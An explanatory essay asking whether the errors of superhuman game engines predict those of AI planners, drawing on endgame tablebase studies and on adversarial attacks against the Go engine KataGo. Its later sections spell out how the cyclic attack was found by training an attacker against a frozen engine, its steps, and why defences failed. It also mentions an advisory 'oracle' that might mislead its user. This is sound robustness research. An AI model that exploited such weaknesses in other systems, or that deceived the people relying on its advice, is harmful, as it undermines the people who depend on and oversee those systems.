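# Whether the errors of game engines predict the errors of superhuman AI planners

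## The argument from game engines to AI planners

Game engines are programs that play board games such as chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The best are far stronger than any human player. In chess the turning point was 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and Go followed about twenty years later. Engines still make mistakes. People often describe these mistakes as rare, confined to narrow blind spots (kinds of situation that seldom arise in ordinary play but in which a strong engine often errs), and understandable once found.

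AI developers are now building systems that plan in much wider fields than board games. A planner here means a system that proposes a course of action for itself or others to carry out. In practice it is usually a language-model agent, which is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. Some of these agents may come to plan research, engineering or public policy better than people do. They would then be superhuman in the same sense as the engines, better on average than the best humans at a stated task but still some way short of perfect. Whether their mistakes would also resemble the engines' depends a good deal on how each kind of system becomes good at its task.

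### How an engine learns to play

The leading open-source Go engines follow the design of AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of each game and no other knowledge of how to play. Its core is a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, in effect a shortlist of moves worth examining. The network also outputs the expected result of the game from that position, where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. These two functions are usually called the policy network and the value network, although in AlphaZero one network performs both.

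Before each move, AlphaZero also runs a tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows one line of play through a tree of possible continuations. At each step it favours a move that the network rates as probable, that has led to good positions so far, and that the search has not yet tried often. When the search reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the search adds it to the tree and includes its value in the averages for the moves that led there. After repeating this process many times from the current position, AlphaZero chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.

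Search visits, the number of positions an engine examines before it moves, are the usual measure of how much computation goes into a move. More visits can make an engine much stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) estimates that KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine, plays about as well as a top-100 European player with no search, and is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits per move.

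The network learns from self-play, that is, from games against copies of itself. It begins with random weights, so the first games are close to nonsense. But every game ends, and the rules then fix its result, z, as −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, so as to shrink this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the gap between the network's predicted result, v, and the actual result, z. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, match π, the final proportions in which the search favoured each move. The third, scaled by a constant c, keeps the weights from growing large. Training therefore moves the value estimate towards the game's result and the move probabilities towards the search's preferences. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from.

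In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion engine of the older hand-crafted type, after four hours of training by self-play. It used 5,000 specialised chips just to play the training games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero then won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

The result z is a win signal, an outcome fixed by the rules that establishes beyond dispute whether the learner succeeded. Self-play also provides coverage, meaning that training includes much of the range of situations the engine will later face. AlphaZero independently discovered each of the twelve most popular human chess openings and played them frequently during training.

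### How a language-model agent learns to act

Developers of a language-model agent first train a large neural network to predict how passages of text continue, a stage called pretraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a model that the company released in September 2026, lists the training data as publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Pretraining text includes many plans and people's opinions of them, but much of it doesn't record whether the plans worked.

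Further training turns the text predictor into an agent, which acts by calling tools. It runs code, searches the web, edits a file or sends an email, then reads the result and picks the next step. Developers improve the agent by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader marks the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned good marks more likely. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can use the same tasks and graders to measure and train agents, with the grade as the reward.

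The grader depends on the task. For software, developers can use unit tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should, without human judgement at the time of grading. Open-ended work needs a looser method and is often graded with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria in ordinary language. Dücker and colleagues studied rubrics for the work of junior investment bankers, on tasks that take a banker five hours on average and produce spreadsheets, slides and documents. The rubrics for 24 such tasks had between 67 and 128 criteria each. Checking a criterion may mean recomputing a figure from its inputs or deciding whether the stated reasons for an acquisition fit the analysis. An agent can do well on a hundred such criteria without settling whether the acquisition was a good idea.

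Long tasks also make it hard to assign credit, a problem that *RubricEM* (2026) discusses in the context of training agents for open-ended research. If an agent is scored only at the end, it is unclear which of its many decisions deserve the credit, and in open-ended research nobody can check intermediate progress objectively. AlphaZero also gets its result only at the end of the game, but its search provides a target for every move because the rules determine exactly which position follows. An agent choosing between two experiments has no comparable rules for searching through their outcomes.

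### What counts as an error

In chess, "error" can have an exact meaning. If both players always choose a move that preserves the best result they can force, each position leads to one definite outcome: a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, define an error as a move that worsens this outcome for the player who makes it. Let V be the outcome for that player, with 1 for a forced win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a forced loss. A move is an error exactly when it lowers V. At least one available move always preserves V, so every error is avoidable.

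Suppose White has a king on g6 and a queen on f1, Black has only a king on h8, and it is White's turn. Moving the queen to f8 gives checkmate. Moving it to f7 leaves Black with no legal move but not in check. This is stalemate, which is a draw, so V falls from 1 to ½. An odd-looking move that keeps the win is not an error. For example, moving the queen to a1 delays checkmate by one move but leaves V at 1.

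To apply this definition, we need to know V, which requires a reference, an independent standard for judging whether a choice is right or wrong. Chess has one for positions with few pieces. Programmers work backwards from finished positions to find the outcome of every position with, for example, six pieces or fewer, and store the results in a table called a tablebase. For most positions with more pieces, this calculation is infeasible.

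A strong engine is not a full replacement. As Anderson and colleagues observe, an engine may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result, and then it is hard to call the lower-ranked move an error. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) uses a softer definition, under which a blunder is a move that lowers the player's probability of winning by ten percentage points or more. This definition covers the whole game, but an estimator that misjudges the probability in some type of position will mislabel the moves there. The two definitions also differ in lost positions, where a player cannot err under the strict definition because the outcome cannot get worse.

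Planning has no V, so the nearest workable definition of an error is a choice that is worse than an available alternative by a stated standard, such as cost, time to completion, or lives saved. Two reviewers with different standards can therefore disagree about whether a step was an error even if both understand the plan correctly.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting planners to err as engines do runs as follows.

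1. Engine errors are rare.
2. The errors that remain cluster in blind spots.
3. People understand these errors once someone has found them.
4. What produces this pattern in engines is also present in superhuman planners.

Therefore the errors of superhuman planners will follow the same pattern.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about games and can be tested on games. The argument depends most on premise 4, and there is a reasonable case for it. Wang and colleagues argue that a Go engine must have weaknesses somewhere, because the game is too complex for perfect play to be tractable. They add that self-play will tend to have already found and removed the weaknesses that are easy to discover. Together these points predict roughly what premises 1 and 2 describe, which is few errors in common situations and some remaining errors in situations that training seldom reached. Reinforcement learning might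 work on a planner in the same way. Frequent mistakes would reduce reward, so training would remove them and leave the mistakes in unusual cases.

This account gives little support to premise 3. A Go player can see why a move lost because someone can play out its refutation, the line of play that shows what was wrong with it, and count the score at the end. This is possible because of how Go works, and nothing in the training procedure favors errors that are easy to explain. A planner trained by a similar procedure would therefore not necessarily make such errors.

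The premises can also fail one at a time. A system's errors could be very rare but scattered, or tightly clustered around something no person can understand. If premise 4 is false, planners may still have rare, clustered, intelligible errors, but the record of game engines would give no reason to expect that.

This matters most to someone who has to approve a plan they could not have written. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, model that position with a chess player who receives advice from an "oracle", a program far stronger than the player, without knowing whether it is built to help the player win or to make the player lose. The player would have trouble judging the advice even if every oracle were friendly, because optimal moves sometimes look weird to people, and a player who rejects whatever looks strange will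 reject some of the best advice. Miller and colleagues note that a friendly oracle might therefore have to suggest moves that look strong as well as being strong. The player also can't check the advice by working out the right move independently, since a player who could do that wouldn't need the oracle.

If the argument from games holds, a reviewer can do better by learning the planner's few known weaknesses and concentrating on the parts of the plan they affect. Suppose a hypothetical plan has 200 decisions, two of which are errors. If nine in ten errors occur in one known kind of situation, and 20 of the decisions are of that kind, a reviewer who checks only those 20 will catch 1.8 errors on average. If errors are instead spread evenly over the plan, checking 20 decisions will catch 0.2 on average. The number of errors and the number of decisions checked are the same in both cases, so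 the difference comes entirely from premise 2.

The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who looks directly at an error will recognise it (premise 3), and that the list of known weaknesses is close to complete. The second assumption may be the hardest to establish, because the list doesn't show how many weaknesses remain undiscovered.

### Two opposite lessons

People have drawn two opposite lessons about strong AI systems from games. The reassuring one is that such systems seldom err and that people can find their faults. KataGo is decent evidence for it. Go enthusiasts and professionals had played against the engine and analyzed games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they later reported. Finding them took an adversarial policy, a player trained only to beat one fixed opponent by provoking its errors. A Go expert among them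 then studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out, without a computer's help, its "cyclic" attack, which captures a large ring-shaped group of stones.

The same facts also give reason for concern, because experts missed the flaw through years of use even though it was simple enough for a person to learn and exploit. Wang and colleagues conclude that capability alone does not make a system robust, and that robustness takes dedicated effort.

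In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences for Go engines, and newly trained adversaries got past each one. They argue that if robustness (good performance in the worst case) is out of reach in the self-contained domain of Go, it will likely be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications. This inference depends on Go being a favourable case, and they give reasons for thinking it is. Go engines are far above human level. An attacker can choose only among the legal moves each turn. The game is adversarial to begin with, so there is no fundamental trade-off between playing well in general and holding up under attack. Defenders also had a clear target in the cyclic attack, which people understood well enough to teach novices how to answer.

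These lessons conflict less than they seem to. The reassuring one is mainly about how often a system errs in ordinary use, and the worrying one is about what happens when someone searches for its errors. Which matters more depends on whether the plan has opponents who profit from its mistakes, as a negotiating strategy or a plan for securing a computer network does and a schedule for maintaining a water system doesn't.

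The worrying lesson also rests on a weaker assumption. It requires only that open-ended planning be at least as hard to make robust as Go, not that planners share the engines' pattern of errors. That assumption could still be wrong. Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in a Go engine with a quite different type of neural network, and they name self-play as a likely remaining cause, since an engine that only ever plays an opponent identical to itself may stop exploring. Language-model agents mostly learn in other ways. If self-play is the cause, agents might escape this weakness, but the Go results would then also be a poor guide to where the agents' own errors lie.

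Three differences between games and open-ended planning bear on premise 4. Open-ended plans usually have no clear win signal, so training can preserve or even reward errors that the grader misses. They also have no known perfect play to compare them with, so nobody can be certain how often a planner errs or prove that a given step was an error. Finally, self-play cannot exhaustively cover the situations a planner will face, so the cases that training missed may make up a large part of its everyday work.

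## How rare engine errors are when perfect play is known

Strong chess and Go engines make mistakes in full games, and this can be shown without knowing what perfect play is. If both sides played perfectly, every game from the starting position would have the same result. But when engines play themselves, each colour wins some of the games, as Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk from a research group at the University of Alberta. At least one side must therefore have erred in some of those games.

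Counting the errors is harder, because researchers can test premise 1, that engine errors are rare, only on the few kinds of position where perfect play is known.

### Where exact answers exist

In chess, perfect play is known from tablebases, which programmers have completed for all positions with seven or fewer pieces and have started for eight. Each entry gives the forced result, the moves that preserve it, and a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate if the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser delays as long as possible (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022, *On the Road to Perfection?*).

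Go has no equally complete record of perfect play. Stones accumulate during a game, so late positions are no simpler than early ones. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved the game on boards of up to 30 points, while a full board has 361. Even these solutions depend on details of the rules. On a four-by-seven board, Black can win by 28 points under a simple rule against repeating positions, but by only 12 under the stricter rule that computer Go commonly uses.

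Some endgames on a full-size board can also be solved, because safe walls of stones divide the remaining area into small, separate fights. A solver analyses each fight separately, then compares all the moves by how much each improves the position, which is called its incentive. If one move's incentive beats all the others, that move is optimal and the solver can stop. If several incentives are incomparable, it searches only those moves. Husna and Müller (2025) used a solver of this kind in *Analysing KATAGO*. It can handle puzzles with solutions more than 60 moves long.

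Romein and Bal solved awari, a game in which players sow seeds around a row of pits, in 2002. They used the solution to check two programs, Marvin and Softwari, that people had assumed to be almost perfect. Husna and Müller report that one chose a correct move in 82% of cases and the other in 87%. Both had played at world-champion level in the 2000 Computer Olympiad, according to Sadmine, Husna and Müller in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*. A program can therefore beat every available opponent and still err often, as long as its opponents err more.

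### Chess endings

Human players provide a baseline. Anderson and colleagues took positions with up to six pieces from about 200 million online amateur games and a million games between top tournament players, and used tablebases to find the blunders. They describe the danger of a position by its blunder potential, β, the share of legal moves that worsen the result. Someone who moved at random would blunder at a rate of exactly β. Real players do better, roughly as if they were c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, which makes their error rate

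β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit is c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives error rates of about 6% and 1%. When nine in ten are blunders, it gives 38% and 8%, so the top players' rate rises about eightfold with no change in their skill. The danger of a position can outweigh a large difference in ability. Anderson and colleagues found that players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of legal moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were.

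Haque and colleagues ran a similar test on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. They used version 0.27 and compared two networks, the strongest of its series as of May 2021 and one from very early in training. The test covered every position in nine types of ending with three or four pieces, except those where all moves lead to the same result. This table pools their counts for the four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions.

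| Error rate, four pieces | No search | 400 visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. It made none in positions with three pieces. These errors are rare, even though the search was small. The comparison with people is only rough, because Haque and colleagues counted each possible position once, while Anderson and colleagues counted positions as often as players reached them.

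Even here, errors were more common than average in some kinds of position. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the positions are draws. The strong network without search erred on 2% of those draws and on 0.15% of the wins. Search removed the short-range errors in this ending, leaving only errors that involved checkmates at least 35 single moves away.

A small search can also leave an error uncorrected. In one position, two king moves win and a third draws, but the network's value estimate was higher for the drawing move (0.91) than for the better of the winning moves (0.85). The search needed about 12,000 visits to switch to a winning move. Enough search corrected the mistake in all the chess examples that Haque and colleagues examined.

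Sadmine and colleagues extended the tests to five pieces with Stockfish 15.1, released in 2022, and Leela Chess Zero 0.29.0, the latest version in early 2023. Their main results come from the networks without search. The error rates below pool their counts by number of pieces.

| Pieces | Stockfish 15.1 | Leela Chess Zero 0.29.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Four | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Five | 1.6% | 1.7% |

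The error rate depends more on the type of ending than on the number of pieces. Stockfish erred on 0.09% of the drawn positions with queen and bishop against pawn, and on 9.6% of those with queen against rook. When Sadmine and colleagues added a search of up to 400 positions in four of the endings, both engines made far fewer mistakes.

These rates probably overstate how often the engines err at full strength. To make the comparison fair, Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850, about the level of the best human players. The newer Leela erred on 0.96% of the positions with queen against queen, while the older version in the earlier study erred on 0.15%. The lower setting is a likelier explanation for this difference than the program getting so much worse in two years.

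### Go endgames and problem C.3

Husna and Müller tested KataGo version 1.12.4, from early 2023, with both a strong and a weak network. Their hardest positions were 22 problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, but has only one or two winning moves. They also made a version of each problem with clearer walls, so that the solver could handle it, and had the solver play nine of these to the end. Positions from those games are easier, often with four to ten winning moves. The last set consists of simplified pieces of a single problem, C.11.

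| Correct moves by the strong network | No search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| The same problems, redrawn | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 positions from perfect games | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 positions from parts of C.11 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

With the same network and the same amount of search, KataGo erred on 26.4% of the positions in the first row and 0.3% of those in the last.

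The engine never solved Problem C.3, where White's only winning move is at K1 (column K, row 1). According to the talk by Haque and colleagues, the network initially gave K1 a probability of 10%, and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. Search can often correct poor initial probabilities like these.

In C.3, however, no move appeared to lead to a good position. KataGo estimated White's chance of winning at around 30 to 34%, whereas the true figure after K1 is 100%. Its estimate for K1 rose for a while and then fell back. The search shifted from one losing move to another, and after 25,600 visits it was searching almost only F11, which had started with a low probability. Husna and Müller let the search run past 200,000 visits, and it still never chose K1.

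They found that KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors of similar value, even in some simple endgames. The network hadn't learned the relative values of such moves and often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less, which is enough to lose when half a point decides the game.

More search did not always help. Husna and Müller doubled the number of visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. With the weak network, KataGo improved steadily on the hard problems and reached about 60%. With the strong network, its success rate rose at first and then began to fall. On the redrawn version of C.11, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one as the search continued. Its estimates were high for every move in that problem, including the losing ones, and low for every move in C.3, including the winning one. In both cases the estimates did not reliably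 separate good moves from bad, so extra visits could change KataGo's choice more or less by chance.

Husna and Müller also had KataGo play matches against the solver, starting from positions that KataGo could win. It kept the win in 90.8% of the games from the easier perfect-game set, or 109 of 120 in the talk's count. (The paper gives 500 visits per move for these matches and the talk gives 100.) This is consistent with 98.3% correct moves, because one mistake is enough to lose, so a small error rate per move can become a large one over a whole game. A player who is right 98.3% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting six such decisions right in a row, and a 71% chance with twenty. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every decision is equally hard, which isn't quite true of an endgame that gets simpler as it goes on.

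### Nim and the limits of self-play

AlphaZero's training method can fail almost completely at Nim, a far simpler game than chess or Go. On each turn, a player removes any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Zhou and Riis (2022) chose Nim for *Impartial Games* because a short calculation identifies every winning move.

Perfect play in Nim can be calculated by writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the ones in each column. If all the counts are even, the player to move loses against perfect play. If any count is odd, at least one move makes them all even, and that move wins. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, for example, three of the four counts are odd, and the winning move is to reduce the heap of 9 to 2.

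| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Removing seven counters from the heap of nine leaves two, or 0010 in binary. This is the only move that makes every column count even, at 0, 2, 2 and 4. Zhou and Riis's trained agent instead assigned a probability of 97.4% to removing eight counters, which loses. Of more than four million search visits, about 0.0002% went to the winning move.

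Parity, which is whether a count is odd or even, is hard for neural networks to learn. This is partly because if one heap is hidden, the others don't show who is winning, since the hidden heap could change the parity of any of the counts. In chess, half the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead, and a network can start from such partial evidence and refine its estimate.

Self-play makes the problem worse. Both players blunder early in training, so the eventual winner has often been in a losing position during the game, and the network learns from positions with the wrong label. A modest share of wrong labels can keep the network from learning to predict parity better than chance. The network then gives the search no useful guidance, so the search produces no better moves for the network to imitate, and the loop that made AlphaZero strong doesn't start.

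Zhou and Riis trained agents on five, six and seven heaps. The network distinguished winning positions from losing ones with about 90% accuracy on five heaps, a little over 60% on six, and about 50% on seven, which is no better than chance. The seven-heap game has three winning opening moves, and the agent found none of them in over four million visits.

Two further experiments suggest that parity is the main obstacle. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table containing a separate entry for every position, the agent's accuracy at choosing moves in the five-heap game roughly doubled, to about 80%. They also tried a variant in which each player owns certain heaps and can take counters only from those. Parity doesn't matter in this variant because the best plan is to take one counter at a time, and the agent learned this within ten rounds of training. These were small agents with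 one type of network, and Zhou and Riis say that they aimed to diagnose the difficulty and don't claim to prove that such agents could never master Nim.

They also propose two measures of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position. An "expert" finds a best move in every position that could arise. In a game of Nim that starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, an agent can memorise the winning first move after a little training and look like a champion. To be an expert, it would have to work out the parity of any combination of up to a hundred heaps.

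Engines are called superhuman because of their match results and ratings, which are evidence about the champion measure but can be misleading about the expert measure. For example, the seven-heap agent's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training, while its accuracy in judging positions stayed close to chance.

Parity seldom decides a chess game, and when it does, search usually corrects the network's errors. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela Chess Zero, with a network from about 2021, gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%, but its search found the right move after a few visits. But in a position from a real game between Leela and Stockfish 12, a 2020 version, Leela failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves for White in over a million visits. A conventional chess search would typically have found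 it almost at once.

### Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, July 2026) compared AlphaZero-style agents with exact solvers in two more games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into columns, trying to make a line of four. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

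Kong and colleagues trained one set of agents by ordinary self-play and another with the solver's best moves as an extra training signal. They checked the agents' moves in 60 full games per setting and in a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

| Moves matching the solver | Ordinary agent, full games | Ordinary agent, random positions | Solver-trained agent, full games | Solver-trained agent, random positions |
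|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 58.9% | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 50.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 40.0% | 100% | 82.9% |

The last row illustrates the gap between champion and expert. On the 10 × 11 board, the solver-trained agent made no mistakes in its 60 games, yet it missed the right move in six of 35 positions reached by random play. Perfect games from the start had taken it through only a small part of the possible positions.

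The ordinary agents' low scores are weak evidence about superhuman engines, because these agents probably weren't superhuman. Each learned from only 7,000 self-play games in Chomp or 14,000 in Connect Four. Kong and colleagues compared them with solvers, not with people or other programs. In the sample Connect Four game they print for the ordinary agent, the first move turns a forced win into a forced loss, although the winning move, starting in the centre column, is standard advice for beginners.

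The Connect Four results also use a stricter definition of error than the one used so far. The solver scores faster wins and slower losses higher, and Kong and colleagues count a move as correct only if it gets the highest score available. In the sample game, eight of the 39 moves are wrong by this standard. Only five of the eight changed the result that the player could force, according to the solver's scores. Of the other three, one won more slowly than necessary, and two lost sooner than necessary in positions that were already lost. The 78.5% therefore understates how often the agent preserved the result, though one game can't show by how much. The Chomp figures don't have this problem, because that solver accepts any move that keeps a forced win.

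KataGo's error rate also depends on whether any winning move counts as correct. In positions where one incentive beats all the others, KataGo with 100 visits kept the win 97.6% of the time (an error rate of about 2%), but it chose a move with the best incentive only 85% of the time (an error rate of 15%).

### Rare among which positions?

An error rate is an average over some set of positions. If e(x) is the chance that an engine errs in position x, and p(x) is the share of its decisions that it makes in that position, then

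error rate = Σ p(x) e(x)

The engine and its search settings determine e. How people use the engine determines p, which can change a great deal while the engine stays the same. Suppose KataGo errs on 26.4% of hard positions and 0.3% of easy ones, as it did on the two extreme sets of Go endgames. Its overall error rate is then about 0.33% if one position in a thousand is hard, and about 13% if half are. An opponent can also raise the rate by steering the game towards hard positions.

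Premise 1 is true of some sets of positions and false of others. Leela's error rate was one in 29,000 over all the positions in certain four-piece endings, and KataGo's was one in four on problems from a book on difficult endgames. Nobody knows the error rate for chess or Go as a whole, because openings and middlegames, like plans, have no exact answers to check against. The tests do show that an engine can be far better than any human overall and still fail on a large share of the hardest positions.

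A planner's average error rate depends largely on which problems people give it. If most of them are routine scheduling, the rate might well be low. But people have most reason to consult a superhuman planner about problems they can't solve themselves, and those probably include more hard ones than usual.

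## Whether engine errors are confined to blind spots

How much an opponent can raise an engine's error rate by steering the game depends on r, the share of games that reach a given kind of position, and e, the chance that the engine makes a game-losing mistake there. A blind spot has a small r in ordinary play and a large e.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 ordinary games reaches a certain kind of position, and the engine loses 90% of those games. This weakness then makes it lose 0.0009% of ordinary games. But an opponent who can force that kind of position in 90% of games will win 81% of games that way, even though the engine's loss rate in such positions is still 90%.

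These numbers also raise a problem for premise 2, that the remaining errors cluster in blind spots. Suppose the same engine makes scattered miscalculations that worsen its result in one ordinary game in a hundred. The blind spot then accounts for only about one in 1,100 of the mistakes that worsen its results. A weakness rare enough to go unnoticed for years can't account for most of an engine's errors in ordinary play unless the engine makes almost no others. KataGo does seem to make others, since it failed to win about one in ten won endgames in its matches against the solver.

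Premise 2 is more plausible for games against an opponent who is looking for weaknesses. The best evidence about those games comes from attacks on KataGo.

### How the cyclic attack works

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. The empty points directly next to a stone are its liberties. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

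The cyclic attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker builds a sturdy group in an area where KataGo has room to surround it.
2. KataGo surrounds it. The surrounding stones link up end to end and form a ring, with the attacker's group inside.
3. The attacker places stones around the outside of the ring, which cuts it off from KataGo's other stones.
4. The attacker fills the ring's liberties one at a time. KataGo could often still save the ring, but it plays small moves elsewhere.
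5. The attacker fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises human players to carry on with the fourth step even if a count of the liberties suggests that they can't win the race. KataGo doesn't defend the ring because it misjudges how safe the ring is. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture.

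The loss is usually too large to recover from. In six sample games on the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo played without search and lost to the attacker by 106 to 138 points.

### How Wang and colleagues trained the attacker

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker with a variant of AlphaZero's method. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. This required the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack didn't use the network's weights.

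An attacker with random weights would lose every game to a full-strength KataGo and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore started the attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and then to the strongest network with more and more search.

Before it found the cyclic attack, this method found a weakness in how KataGo ends games. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker learned to leave a few stones in KataGo's territory and get KataGo to pass too early, while the attacker was still ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but it worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained a new attacker against the patched engine. That attacker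 found the cyclic attack, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at the superhuman setting of 4,096 visits per move. More search lowered its win rate, but only to 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million. These last two figures are rough, as each comes from 50 games. Ten million visits is impractical for most purposes because it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

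The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. This is good evidence that it wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, because a player who beat KataGo through greater all-round skill wouldn't lose to amateurs.

Other engines have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman engines. Those rates are low, but a player of amateur strength should win almost none of these games, and the attacker planned its moves as if its opponent were KataGo. A human who understands the attack can adapt it better. The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and others have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

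### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested each of their three defences by training a new attacker, or retraining an old one, against the defended engine.

KataGo's developers began training the engine on hand-made positions in December 2022. They started 0.08% of its self-play games, or about one in 1,250, from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. As Go players online found other versions of the attack, the developers added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, reported that the network's judgement of many cyclic positions had changed dramatically within two months.

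The network improved first in positions close to the final capture. Wu, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, explained that the improvement would take longer to spread to earlier positions. He thought a careful attacker could probably still win by making the capture inevitable long before it happened.

By May 2023 the network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But the attacker began to win again when Wang and colleagues resumed its training against this network. Tseng and colleagues had similar success against networks from December 2023 and May 2024, even though Wu had added positions from their attackers to the training data between those dates.

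Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained a copy of KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved engine. The engine played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to keep its general strength.

In each round the engine trained against an attacker and soon beat it in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The final engine also did well against the attackers from earlier rounds. The ninth attacker, trained against that final engine, still beat it often, although the attacker's training took only 26% as much computation as the engine's.

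Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate engines. Using less than 5% of the engine's computation, it won 81% of games when the engine used 512 visits. When the engine used 4,096 visits, the attacker won only 4%, and further training stopped helping. The arms race did make the engine harder to attack, at least for a new attacker when the engine searches a lot.

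KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training an engine from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

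This transformer engine won two of three games against Go professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained version won far more often. The transformer also misjudged cyclic positions on boards as small as 11 by 11. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause of this weakness, though they say a much deeper transformer might not have it.

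The table gives the results for attackers that trained against the engine in question. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute that did much of the work.

| Defended engine | Search visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
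| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are hard to compare because each attacker had a different amount of training. For instance, the May 2024 network may be no weaker than the December 2023 network, even though its attacker won more often at the same number of visits. But every attacker in the table won by capturing a ring.

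### The gift attack

One of the new attackers won in a different way. Tseng and colleagues started its training from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, to encourage exploration. The new attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 KataGo network playing at 512 visits. They estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

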